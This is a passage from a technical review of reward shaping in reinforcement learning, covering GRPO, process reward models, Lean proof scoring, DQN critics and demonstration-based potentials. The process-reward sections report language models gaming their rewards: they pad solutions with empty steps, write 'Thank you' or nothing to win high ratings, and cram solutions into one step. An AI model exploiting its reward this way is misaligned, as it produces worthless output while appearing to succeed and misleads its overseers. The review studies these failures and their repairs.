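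Rewards affect a GRPO update only through these advantages, so the shaped and unshaped models stay identical throughout training if both runs use the same random numbers. The potentials of all later contexts cancel, so an excellent potential has no more effect than a random one. The same holds for γ below 1, as long as the sum uses the same γ as the shaping term. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) similarly concludes that a reward shared by all members of a group, such as credit to everyone when at least one attempt succeeds, has no effect on GRPO's updates.

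This is unfortunate for hard tasks, where a designer would most want shaping. If all four attempts fail, their scores are equal, so the group gives no training signal, a problem that *XRPO* (2025) describes as critical. Exact shaping turns four scores of 0 into four scores of −0.2, which are still equal. A PPO agent in the same position could still follow the potential through its untrained critic.

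The cancellation also requires Φ(x₀) to be the same in every attempt. A language model that rates the starting context separately for each attempt may return 0.1 for one and 0.3 for another. If every attempt in the group fails, that noise would be the only difference between the totals, and dividing by the standard deviation would scale it up to advantages of normal size. Scoring x₀ once per group avoids this.

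### Step-level returns turn the potential into a baseline

A trainer can instead give each step the return that follows it. When the outcome is the only task reward and γ = 1, the plain return is the same at every step, but the shaped return from step t is the outcome minus Φ(x_t). Subtracting the group's mean total, which is the mean outcome m minus Φ(x₀), leaves

Â_t = outcome − [Φ(x_t) + m − Φ(x₀)].

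The term in brackets is a baseline that serves as the critic's value for x_t. The group's results correct its overall level, so if Φ is too low by 0.3 in every context, the error cancels out. The table continues the example with three-step versions of one successful and one failed attempt, omitting the division by the standard deviation.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: Φ before the step | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
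| Success: advantage without shaping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success: advantage with shaping | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Failure: Φ before the step | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Failure: advantage without shaping | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Failure: advantage with shaping | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Step 2 now gets most of the blame for the failure because it took the attempt from a promising context to a poor one. The successful attempt gets less credit for its later steps, when success already looked likely. Like any poor baseline, a poor potential adds noise without biasing the average update, but here the noise persists because no critic learns the correction V − Φ.

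How much of the potential remains depends on which returns the trainer averages for the baseline. *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) sorts steps into bins and subtracts each bin's average return. With a single bin for all steps, the result is the formula above. With one bin per time step, the difference between Φ(x_t) and the group's average potential at that time remains. With one bin per state, all the returns in a bin contain the same −Φ(x_t), so the potential cancels again. That would rarely happen with text, since two attempts almost never share a context after the first few tokens.

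Their experiments indicate when such a baseline might be worth having. They compared PPO with a version that replaced the critic with one bin per time step. On a simulated lunar landing task with 128 parallel attempts, the version without a critic scored 257 and PPO scored 201, but with four attempts it scored 74 and PPO scored 118. Language-model groups are often small (Cheng and colleagues used eight attempts), so a potential that distinguishes good contexts from bad ones could help there, but none of these experiments included a potential.

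Standardising the individual step rewards before adding them up breaks the telescoping. Suppose two equally successful attempts, one of two steps and one of eight, each have shaping rewards that total −0.2. The average over all ten steps is −0.04. Subtracting this average from every step reward changes the totals to −0.12 and +0.12, so the longer attempt now looks better only because it has more steps.

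### Two errors that add a new reward

If the final context has a non-zero potential, an attempt's total reward is its outcome plus Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀). Subtracting the group mean removes Φ(x₀), which all attempts share, but Φ(x_T) differs between attempts and acts as a second score for the finished answer. In the group with outcomes 1, 0, 0 and 1, suppose the second answer is wrong but convincing and gets a final potential of 0.9, while the others get 0.5. The advantages become 0.94, −0.47, −1.41 and 0.94, so the convincing wrong answer is penalized a third as much as the other wrong answer.

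If all four attempts fail, the same final potentials give the convincing answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Scaling the potential down, even to a hundredth of its size, would not change these advantages, because the attempts differ only in their leftover potential and the standard deviation shrinks with it.

The discount can also go wrong. If the shaping term contains a γ below 1 but the trainer adds the terms up without discounting, an attempt that ends with zero potential has a shaping total of

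−Φ(x₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(x₁) + Φ(x₂) + … + Φ(x_(T−1))].

Each intermediate context now incurs a penalty if its potential is positive. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5 throughout, the total penalty is about 0.1 for an answer of 20 tokens and 5 for one of 1,000, so a wrong short answer would score higher than a correct long one. The opposite mistake, discounting the sum but leaving γ out of the shaping term, rewards the agent for staying in high-potential contexts, as in the corridor.

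*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) contains both errors. Its method learns a shaping function on 64 auxiliary tasks and adds it to the GRPO reward, which Chu claims leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The formula sums γΦ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t) over tokens without discounting and does not set the final potential to zero. Chu argues that the sum depends only on the first and last states, so it doesn't depend on the policy. But the last state contains the whole response, which the policy generates.

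Chu reports large gains over plain GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three runs. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. An exact shaping term could not have produced either gain, because GRPO would have cancelled it. The shaping function more likely worked as a second reward model, since it takes the complete response as input and is trained partly to score preferred responses above rejected ones. The results may well support adding that extra reward, but they are not evidence that potential-based shaping helps GRPO.

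### Process rewards that sum step scores

A process reward model is a network trained to rate each step of a solution. Its ratings resemble potentials, and a designer could use them as potentials by rewarding the change in rating from one step to the next. Using the sum of the ratings as the reward instead encourages the model being trained to write more steps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step ratings. The model learned to pad its solutions with short, empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji, and one such solution received a return of 146.42. The researchers used PPO, which has a critic, but the problem lies in the reward. They then tried two repairs, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each rating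 and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can't add to the return. Delta gives each step its own rating minus the next step's rating.

| Reward added to the reward for correct answers | What the added rewards sum to | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.58 |
| Step ratings | All ratings | 11.16 |
| Clip | At most 0 | 30.30 |
| Delta | The first step's rating | 30.68 |
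| Clip and Delta | The first step's clipped rating | 31.44 |

The untrained model scored 24.90%. The 11.16% figure was measured after the first of five epochs because performance fell severely later. Standardising the ratings only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.66% after two epochs and 12.36% after five.

Delta's rewards telescope, but they aren't potential differences. The return from any step before the last is that step's rating plus the reward for a correct answer, so the model can raise its return by writing a step that the rater scores highly. An exact potential difference would reward each step with the rating after it minus the rating before it, and would subtract the final rating at the end. The only rating left in the return would then be that of the context before the step, which the step cannot affect. Delta does limit how much the model can gain from high ratings. A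 rating is at most 1, and Gao and colleagues gave correct answers a weight of 5, so a high rating could never add more to the return than a correct answer.

The repaired rewards help only slightly. Clip and Delta together beat the plain outcome reward by 0.86 percentage points, and with 5,000 test problems the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.65 points. With greedy decoding, the combination raised MATH accuracy over the outcome reward by 0.22 to 0.86 points on five of six models and lowered it by 0.42 points on the sixth.

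Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in training with group baselines. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with process rewards, comparing each response with seven others to the same problem. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. In one example, the process reward model rated the opening "thinking" steps highly and the mistaken solution steps poorly, so the summed returns made thinking steps more likely and solution steps less likely.

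Their remedy, PURE, values a response approximately by its lowest-rated step, weighting the ratings so that the lowest dominates the sum. Extra steps can't raise the minimum, so the value stays within the range of a single rating. Training remained stable for over 200 steps and reached a reported average of 49.3, against 48.3 for a model that learned only from correct answers, though the five individual scores in the paper average 48.3 for both. Adding correct-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3, but nearly all of this lead comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test where the score was 82.5 instead of 60.

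The minimum is not a potential difference either, and it does not protect against errors in the process reward model. With process rewards alone, the PURE model began to exploit the process reward model at around step 270 and ended up writing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, which received high ratings. With an exact potential difference, such a reply would have received a total reward of −Φ(x₀), the same as any other wrong answer.

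The choice of baseline caused a separate failure. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward per step from every step, responses with more steps had more subtracted in total, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. This is the same length effect as in the two-attempt example, with the opposite sign.

### Step scores from a proof checker

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) replaced the learned rater with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports where the first error occurs. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1.

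Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate from each tactic's score and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. They do not sum the scores of later tactics. In a group of four attempts with two successes, the additions are 0.5 for tactics in successful proofs and −0.55 or −0.6 for tactics in failed ones. The addition therefore mostly reflects whether the proof succeeded, and the location of the error changes it by only 0.05.

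The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled proofs was correct. All rows start from the same 7-billion-parameter prover, STP-Lean.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Outcome and tactic scores | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Outcome and tactics, no distinction before and after the error | 58.7 | 18.1 |
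| Returns that sum later tactic scores | 57.5 | 18.6 |

Training with the combined reward scored 1.3 points higher than outcome-only training on MiniF2F, or about three of its 244 problems, and no higher on ProofNet. Giving all tactics in failed proofs the same score kept more than half of the MiniF2F gain. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra weight on each tactic's first token, which names the tactic and largely determines the next move.

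An appendix relates the scores to potential-based shaping. The ideal potential would be the probability of completing the proof from the current prefix, falling to zero at the first error. Kim and Yun call this a "normative model" for the design of their rewards and explicitly claim no guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy. They observe that any sequence of rewards along one fixed proof can be written as differences in a potential, by starting from zero at the end and working backwards. But the resulting potential can differ between proofs, which justifies their caution. A successful proof of five tactics gives the starting state a potential of −5, while a failed proof of the same theorem, with two sound tactics followed by three at or after the error, gives it a potential of 0.4. A true potential has a single value for each state. Here the starting state's value varies between proofs,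 so subtracting the group mean does not cancel it.

Their scores also differ from the ideal potential when a proof goes wrong without raising an error. In one failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model tried a general equation on several small numbers, then called a tactic that could not handle what remained. Lean accepted every step before that call, so those steps received only the milder penalty. A good estimate of the chance of finishing the proof would have started to fall while the model was still trying numbers.

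## What a neural action-value network does with a potential

Another large family of agents chooses actions by comparing predicted action values, which it learns by bootstrapping from the next state. Every update includes a shaping reward, with no long sum in which most of the potentials could cancel. Wiewiora proved that when the values are stored in a table, a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the starting values. A network has to fit the potential with the same weights it uses for everything else. If it fits the potential badly, shaping can change which action has the highest predicted value, even after long training.

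### Learning action values from replayed experience

A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes a state as input and outputs one value per action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. It stores each transition (s, a, r, s') in a replay buffer, draws random batches from the buffer, and moves Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ max Q⁻(s', a').

Here Q⁻ is the target network, an older copy of the same network. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) describes the usual scheme, in which the agent copies the current weights into the target network only at fixed intervals. Without this delay, every update would also change the targets.

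A DQN can't compare infinitely many actions, such as all possible joint torques of a robot. TD3 and SAC, two actor-critic methods that also use a replay buffer, train a second network, the actor, to output actions for which the critic predicts high values. The critic takes both the state and the action as input. Both methods normally train two critics and use the lower prediction in the target, to counter overestimation. SAC also adds a reward bonus for randomness in the policy. The theory still holds with both features, because the potential shifts both critics equally, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* proves that action values which include SAC's bonus also fall by Φ(s) for every action.

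*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses SAC rather than PPO on the grounds that PPO's multi-step returns cancel the intermediate shaping terms. The terms cancel completely only at λ = 1, but SAC's usual one-step target corresponds to λ = 0, where the potential has the most influence on an untrained critic.

### Why a new network does not start at Φ

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses agents that act greedily apart from occasional random actions. When action values are stored in a table, shaping does not change the quantity that governs how efficiently such an agent explores. The paper attributes the gains from shaping seen in practice to optimistic or pessimistic starting values. So it matters what happens to those starting values in a neural network.

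A new network's outputs come from random weights. Müller and Kudenko fed valid states from two small control tasks to untrained DQNs and mostly got values between −1 and 1. In the corridor, the imperfect potential produces shaped rewards between −0.36 and 0.21, so random differences that large could easily hide them at first. The values of states the agent has never visited can also drift, because an update for one state changes weights that other states share, whereas in a table an action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it.

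A designer could instead train the network to output Φ(s) for every action before reinforcement learning begins and then use only the plain reward. This would only approximate the table's starting values, and later updates could overwrite Φ in states the agent has not yet reached.

The shaped network also has to learn Q − Φ instead of Q, just as PPO's critic has to learn V − Φ. A table can store either equally well, but one may be harder for a network to learn.

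### Adding the potential to the output

The identity for PPO's critic has a DQN version, so an exact equivalence is still available. Let N(s, a) be the output of an ordinary network, define Q(s, a) = Φ(s) + N(s, a), and train on the plain reward. The TD error is

r + γ max[Φ(s') + N⁻(s', a')] − Φ(s) − N(s, a)

= r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max N⁻(s', a') − N(s, a).

The second line is the TD error of N when it is trained alone on the shaped reward. A fixed Φ has no weights to train, so the gradients match too. If the two agents start with the same weights and use the same random numbers, they stay identical, including their replay buffers and target networks.

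Setting the last layer's weights to zero makes N start at zero, so Q starts at exactly Φ, as in the table. *Residual Policy Learning* (2018) initialized the last layer this way in a policy network that learns corrections to an existing controller. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained DQNs with the same architecture, in which a fixed function is added to the trainable output. Those fixed functions were random and were used to express uncertainty.

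A critic that starts at Φ doesn't initially help an actor choose between actions, because Φ(s) is the same for every action. The actor can only learn from differences in N between actions, which take some training to appear. *Residual Policy Learning* addressed a related problem, in which an untrained critic can spoil a good initial policy, by training the critic alone until its loss fell below a threshold. Delaying the actor's training in the same way might help here.

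The sum also keeps Φ out of any processing of the rewards. Agents for Atari games, for example, often clip rewards to between −1 and 1. Clipping shaped rewards can break the telescoping, much as rescaling them does in PPO. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation, replay buffers and bootstrapped critics among the parts of a deep learning pipeline under which optimality guarantees must still hold. With Φ in the output, clipping affects only the task reward. But the sum doesn't make a badly shaped potential easier to fit.

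### When a linear critic can absorb the potential

For a linear critic, one can say exactly when the fit succeeds. Let the critic be w·ψ(s, a), where ψ is a fixed list of features and w a list of weights. Take a fixed policy and a fixed distribution of transitions. TD learning settles where

E[ψ(s, a)(r + γ w·ψ(s', a') − w·ψ(s, a))] = 0.

Assume this has a single solution. The equation is linear in the rewards, so the solution for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their solutions. Now consider the reward Φ(s) − γΦ(s'), which is the shaping term with its sign reversed. Its true value is Φ(s). Call the TD solution for it Φ̂(s, a), which is the critic's own approximation of the potential. With Q̂ for the solution on the plain reward and Q̃ for the solution on the shaped reward,

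Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Φ̂(s, a).

Suppose Φ lies in the span of the features, meaning that some weights u give u·ψ(s, a) = Φ(s) for every state and action. With those weights, every TD error for the reversed shaping reward is zero, so Φ̂ = Φ, and the plain and shaped solutions differ by exactly Φ. Conversely, Φ̂ is always a weighted sum of features, so it can't equal a potential outside their span.

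Outside the span, Φ̂ can depend on the action even though Φ does not. For two actions a and b,

Q̃(s, a) − Q̃(s, b) = [Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, b)] − [Φ̂(s, a) − Φ̂(s, b)].

If the last bracket exceeds the first, the greedy policy changes.

The corridor shows both cases. The critic has three features: a constant, the position, and an indicator that is 1 for a forward step. The weight on the indicator is the estimated gain from stepping forward instead of back, so this estimate is the same in all three states. The critic evaluates the policy of always going forward, using data in which each of the six state-action pairs appears equally often.

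| Potential of states 0, 1 and 2 | In the span? | Estimated gain from stepping forward |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | – | 0.128 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Yes | 0.128 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | No | 0.124 |
| 20, 24, 36 | No | −0.026 |

A potential that rises evenly with position changes nothing. The imperfect potential does slight damage, but at 40 times the scale it makes the critic prefer stepping back everywhere. This happens because scaling the potential also scales the misfit, while the differences in action value that come from the task stay the same size. More data of the same kind would not help, because learning settles at these values.

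When Φ lies in the span, the result also holds for Q-learning, where the evaluated policy changes during training. A shaped learner that starts from weights w − u makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts from w. When Φ lies outside the span, no such simple rule holds, because a changed greedy policy also changes the targets and the data.

Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same shift in the weights for potentials within the span. They also find that a potential proportional to the value function changes how much the critic has to learn but not how fast it learns. Other potentials can speed up learning if what remains to be learned lies along features that vary a lot in the data.

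Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, explain more precisely which potentials make approximation easier for a limited critic. They approximate a fixed policy's advantages with a small number of features, while computing the effect of the immediate reward exactly. Shaping doesn't change the true advantages, but it does change the approximation error. That error depends only on how the expected value of V − Φ at the next state differs between actions, minus the part of this difference that the features can express. In a task that never ends, a potential that is too high by 10 everywhere therefore adds no approximation error. A potential that is much closer to V on average can still increase the approximation error if V − Φ differs between the states that competing actions lead to. Setting Φ = V removes the error. A DQN does not treat the immediate reward separately, so the formula doesn't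 apply to it directly.

Most of this applies to neural networks only as intuition. A network's output is linear in the features its last hidden layer computes, but training changes those features, so there is no fixed span to check. Bordelon and colleagues note that their analysis can cover networks in the "lazy" regime, where the features barely change, but not networks that adapt their features to the task. A large network may well learn Q − Φ eventually. The linear case suggests that trouble will come mainly from large potentials and from sharp jumps that the value function lacks, but it doesn't predict how much trouble to expect.

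*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) avoided one such jump by defining Φ so that it stays continuous when the agent completes a delivery. It trained a small DQN in a world of 25 cells, only four of which affect the reward. The paper also claims that shaping cannot introduce a new divergence between the reward and the intended goal. The theorem supports that claim for the optimal policy, but not for the policy a network has reached when training stops.

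### Small action gaps

The action gap limits how much misfit a critic can have before it ranks the wrong action first. In the corridor, stepping back loses two steps, one going back and one returning, so it is worth γ² times as much as stepping forward. That is 19% less with γ = 0.9, but only about 2% less with γ = 0.99, which deep agents often use.

If a state has a value and a potential of 0.5, and stepping forward is worth 0.5 and stepping back 0.490, the correct shaped values are 0 and −0.010. A critic that fits Q perfectly but overestimates the potential by 5% for the forward action alone subtracts 0.525 instead of 0.5 for that action. It outputs −0.025 for forward and −0.010 for back, so the agent steps back. Any overestimate above 2% would cause the same mistake, or above 0.2% if the potential were ten times larger.

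An unshaped critic has the same weakness, since an error of 2% in Q also reverses the choice. A potential close to V can make the problem easier, because the critic then no longer has to represent a gap of 0.010 between values near 0.5. Potentials are risky when they are about as large as V but vary differently across states.

### States the agent cannot tell apart

Some fitting errors don't depend on the network's size. A potential may be computed from camera images while the agent receives only joint angles and object positions. Suppose a background lamp has no effect on the task, but the potential is 0.2 when the lamp is off and 0.8 when it is on. The agent's inputs and the plain value, q, are the same in both cases. The critic should output q − 0.2 with the lamp off and q − 0.8 with it on, but it can give only one output for the same inputs. If the two states are equally common, it learns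 q − 0.5. Adding back the potential gives q − 0.3 with the lamp off and q + 0.3 with it on, and further training does not remove these errors. If the lamp were off 90% of the time, the errors would be −0.06 and +0.54.

The errors are just noise if the lamp changes at random, but if an action switches it on, a one-step learner learns a lasting false preference for that action. With γ = 0.99, arriving with the lamp on earns 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, more than arriving with it off. The critic predicts the same value for the next state either way, so nothing cancels the bonus, whereas complete returns would cancel it.

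The extra information can also be useful, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar pointed out for agents with a narrow view. If the two states had really been worth 0.2 and 0.8, V − Φ would be zero in both, and the potential would supply exactly the information missing from the agent's inputs. The damage comes from variation in V − Φ, not in Φ itself, among states that look alike to the agent.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) combined an image-based potential with PPO agents that observed the robot's and objects' states, on eight simulated manipulation tasks with a binary reward for success. The paper says that the invariance guarantee does not apply because the potential depends on only part of the state. This seems too pessimistic, because the potential is still a function of the state as long as the state determines the image, and the theorem allows any number of states to share a score. The lamp problem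 arises when the image shows something that the agent's inputs leave out.

### Scoring the same state twice

A language model that rates states may give the same state a different score each time. Suppose each score is Φ(s) plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The agent gains γ times one score on arriving in a state and loses another on leaving it. If the state is scored separately each time, the noise doesn't cancel, and every state visited adds to the variance of the shaping return. With γ = 0.99, the standard deviation of that return over a long episode is about 10σ. For σ = 0.1 that is 1, as large as the corridor's reward for reaching the goal. If the agent reuses one score for both transitions, the noise from intermediate states cancels along with their potentials, leaving only the starting state's noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

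Using a shared score also helps a DQN, even though it never adds up the rewards of a whole episode. After the agent leaves a state, the critic can learn to offset the score used in that transition. If the bonus for arriving used the same score, this offset also cancels the noise in that bonus. Otherwise, the difference between the two scores remains in the target. That difference would average out over many visits, but an agent in a large environment may visit a state only once and then replay that transition many times. Taking the maximum over actions makes the error worse because it favours values that happen to be too high.

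The agent should therefore score each state once, on arrival, and store the score with both transitions that involve the state. This also halves the number of model calls. Averaging several scores before storing the result reduces the noise further, and averaging four halves it. A shared score can still be inaccurate, and if the agent scores the same state again on later visits, each visit acts like another look-alike state.

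Another way to get repeatable scores is to train a separate network on the model's judgments and use its output as the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds a potential for SAC from a vision-language model's preferences between pairs of images. Once frozen, such a network always returns the same number for the same image. Noise in the judgments then becomes a fixed error in Φ, which telescopes like any other potential but may be hard for the critic to fit.

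### Shaped networks in experiments since 2025

Müller and Kudenko's tests with DQN favour shaping. On Cart Pole, where the agent keeps a pole balanced on a cart, the potential rewarded a small pole angle. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, it rewarded speed. They passed both quantities through an exponential function and ran each setting ten times. Without an added offset, the shaped agents learned Cart Pole faster than unshaped ones, reached a better policy there, and solved Mountain Car reliably, which the unshaped agents did not. Some offsets spoiled these results. Shaping is also about as easy for the critic as it can be in both tasks, because the pole angle and the car's velocity are among the network's inputs.

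*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential and reports faster training on Atari games. A network of the same kind can represent this potential. But the potential changes throughout training, so the results above for a fixed Φ don't cover it.

*RECREG* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It trains agents under safety rules written as an automaton, a small diagram of states and transitions that tracks whether the agent is complying. The potential was based on the length of the shortest path between the automaton's current state and a target set. Shaping with this potential slightly destabilised the paper's own model-free method, which then settled on a suboptimal policy. In a second method, QL-λ, learning collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A shaping scheme based on cycles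 improved both methods. The shortest-path potential jumps whenever the automaton changes state, which could make it hard to fit, but its scale or offset could equally be the problem. Learning curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

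## Potentials built from demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of the states a person or another program visited while doing the task, and sometimes of the actions they took. The simplest methods assign higher potentials to states closer to the demonstrated ones. But an agent can be close to the demonstrated path without making progress along it.

### Similarity to demonstrated states

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, measure the similarity between a state s and a demonstrated state s_d with a bell-shaped function:

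g(s, s_d) = exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d)).

It equals 1 when the two states are the same and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The matrix Σ sets how fast it falls, and the designer has to tune it for each task. The potential of taking action a in state s is then

Φ(s, a) = max g(s, s_d),

where the maximum runs over the demonstrated states in which the demonstrator took that same action. The potential is high along the demonstrated paths and almost flat everywhere else. Because it depends on the action, the agent keeps the original optimal policy only if it adds Φ(s, a) back to its shaped values when it chooses, as Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020) point out in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*.

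Brys and colleagues tested the method on Cart Pole, using a variant of Q-learning with a linear critic. Averaged over 100 trials, the agent learned much faster with one 128-step demonstration than without shaping. Even two demonstrated steps were enough for a near-optimal policy. They also tested a version of Super Mario Bros, using a single demonstrated run and a table instead of a linear critic. The demonstration sped up learning there too, but the agents used Φ only to set starting values. Adding shaping rewards had worked less well, so the Mario result is evidence for initialization.

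### Near the path or along it

This method uses action labels to determine which action has the higher potential in each state. If the demonstrator went forward in state 1, going forward there has a potential of 1 and going back has a potential of 0. Many demonstrations, such as videos of people, have no action labels, so potentials built from them can only compare states.

Suppose the corridor runs along the edge of an open floor, so the agent can also leave it sideways. One demonstration passes through states 0, 1 and 2 and then enters the goal. Let Φ(s) be the similarity to the nearest of these three states, with a width of one square. All three have a potential of 1, so with γ = 0.9 any step from one to another earns a shaping reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, whether it goes forward or back. Stepping onto the path from one square to the side earns 0.29, but five squares away the potential is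 practically zero whichever way the agent moves. The shaping reward therefore guides the agent to the path only from nearby, and doesn't show it which way to go along the path.

The order of the demonstrated states contains the missing information. In *Perceptual Values from Observation*, Edwards and Isbell (2019) train a network to predict γ^k from an image, where k is the number of steps left in the demonstration. In the corridor, this gives the optimal values because the demonstrator took the shortest route.

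Wang, Warnell and Stone (2022), in *D-Shape*, use the demonstrated states as a series of goals. At time t, the agent's goal g_t is the state the demonstrator reached at time t + 1, and the potential is the negative distance to it:

Φ(s_t, g_t) = −d(s_t, g_t).

The goal advances at every step, so an agent that stands still falls behind. The state includes the time step and the goal, so this is still an ordinary potential. The table gives the shaping term for an agent at time 1, when the demonstrator was in state 1. Distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps.

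| Move | Similarity | Steps left (γ^k) | Distance to the moving goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 forward to 2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| State 1 back to 0 | −0.1 | −0.171 | −1.7 |
| Five squares to the side of state 1, one step closer | 0.0003 | depends on the network | 0.6 |
| Five squares to the side of state 1, one step farther | −0.000004 | depends on the network | −1.2 |

The moving goal gives a clear signal at any distance, but its quality depends on the distance measure. If a wall stood between the agent and the demonstrator's next position, the potential would pull the agent into the wall. The steps-left network learns only from successful demonstrations, so nothing teaches it to give a low value to a dead-end state that looks almost finished.

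D-Shape also relabels past experience. It replaces the goals in a stored step with states the agent actually reached, recomputes the shaping term and learns from the result as well as the original step. Wang and colleagues tested D-Shape with tabular Q-learning on empty grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares, using a single demonstration and 30 runs. D-Shape learned faster than plain Q-learning and a state-only version of Brys and colleagues' potential. Shaping accounted for a large part of the gain and relabelling for the rest. Showing the agent the goals without shaping or relabelling did no better than plain Q-learning. Empty grids are a favourable test because the distance is exactly the number of steps needed. Wang and colleagues leave obstacles and continuous states to future work.

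Edwards and Isbell trained their network on as few as ten videos of people pouring liquid, and its predictions rose as the glass filled in a video it was not trained on. They trained agents only in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, using 1,000 demonstrations from a trained agent. Over five runs, agents that used the predictions as a potential learned much faster than agents with the sparse reward.

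However, their shaped reward is just γV(s') − V(s), with no task reward, because they assume that none is available. If the potential were zero at the end of each episode, all policies would earn the same, so any lasting incentive must come from a non-zero value in the final state. The experiment is better evidence that a learned progress score can serve as a reward than that it works as a potential.

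### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

A designer can also fit a model to all the demonstrations together instead of comparing the agent with individual states. Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first work out a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. It is a weighted sum of features of the state,

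R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_n f_n(s),

and the algorithm chooses the weights so that paths like the demonstrated ones score highly. It needs no model of the environment. The static version of the method uses R itself as the potential. The dynamic version trains a second value function on R during learning and uses that as the potential. The guarantees for such changing potentials come from tabular analyses, which, as Bahrpeyma notes, don't settle how they behave with neural networks and replay.

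A potential defined as a weighted sum can still have a slope outside the demonstrated region, but that slope is extrapolated and may point the agent in the wrong direction.

Suay and colleagues recorded ten human demonstrations in each of two tasks, a maze and Mario. In the maze, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each wall collision. The table compares their agents with one that used no demonstrations and one that used Brys and colleagues' similarity potential.

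| Agent | Maze: total reward over 150 episodes | Mario: total reward over 20,000 episodes | Mario: final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −151,526 | 20.1 million | 1,410 |
| Similarity potential | −159,635 | 22.3 million | 1,268 |
| Inferred reward, static | −93,592 | 22.3 million | 1,432 |
| Inferred reward, dynamic | −113,689 | 25.7 million | 1,399 |

The inferred reward clearly helped during learning. In Mario, the dynamic version overtook the human demonstrator's average of 1,224 points after about 4,000 episodes, compared with 11,000 for the agent without demonstrations. The abstract also claims better final performance than earlier methods, but none of the shaped agents finished significantly above the agent without demonstrations in either task. This is to be expected from policy invariance once all the agents have had enough training.

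The static version scored −7,973 in its first maze episode, while the unshaped agent scored −3,730. If the potential was roughly linear in the agent's position, it would have sloped the same way everywhere and pushed the agent into walls, which could explain the low score.

*Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of potential on three small control tasks. The similarity potential sped up learning by capturing local detail, while the inferred reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

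### Densities and discriminators

Wu and colleagues wanted potentials that could handle the many continuous variables of a robot arm. Their first method trains a normalizing flow, a network that estimates the probability density p(s, a) of the demonstrated states and actions. The potential is

Φ(s, a) = c log(p(s, a) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite.

The logarithm greatly changes the shape of the potential. Suppose the density has the same bell shape as the similarity function in the corridor. Without ε, moving from five squares from the path to four raises the log density by 4.5, while the last step onto the path raises it by only 0.5, so the potential is steepest where the model has the least data. Adding ε makes the potential flat again wherever the density is far below ε. With ε = 0.001, moving from six squares away to five raises the potential by only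 about 0.004c.

Their second method uses a generative adversarial network. A generator produces artificial state-action pairs, and a discriminator D learns to score the demonstrated pairs above the artificial ones. The potential is cD(s, a). Training favors a steady slope in D between the demonstrated and artificial pairs but does little to determine the scores elsewhere.

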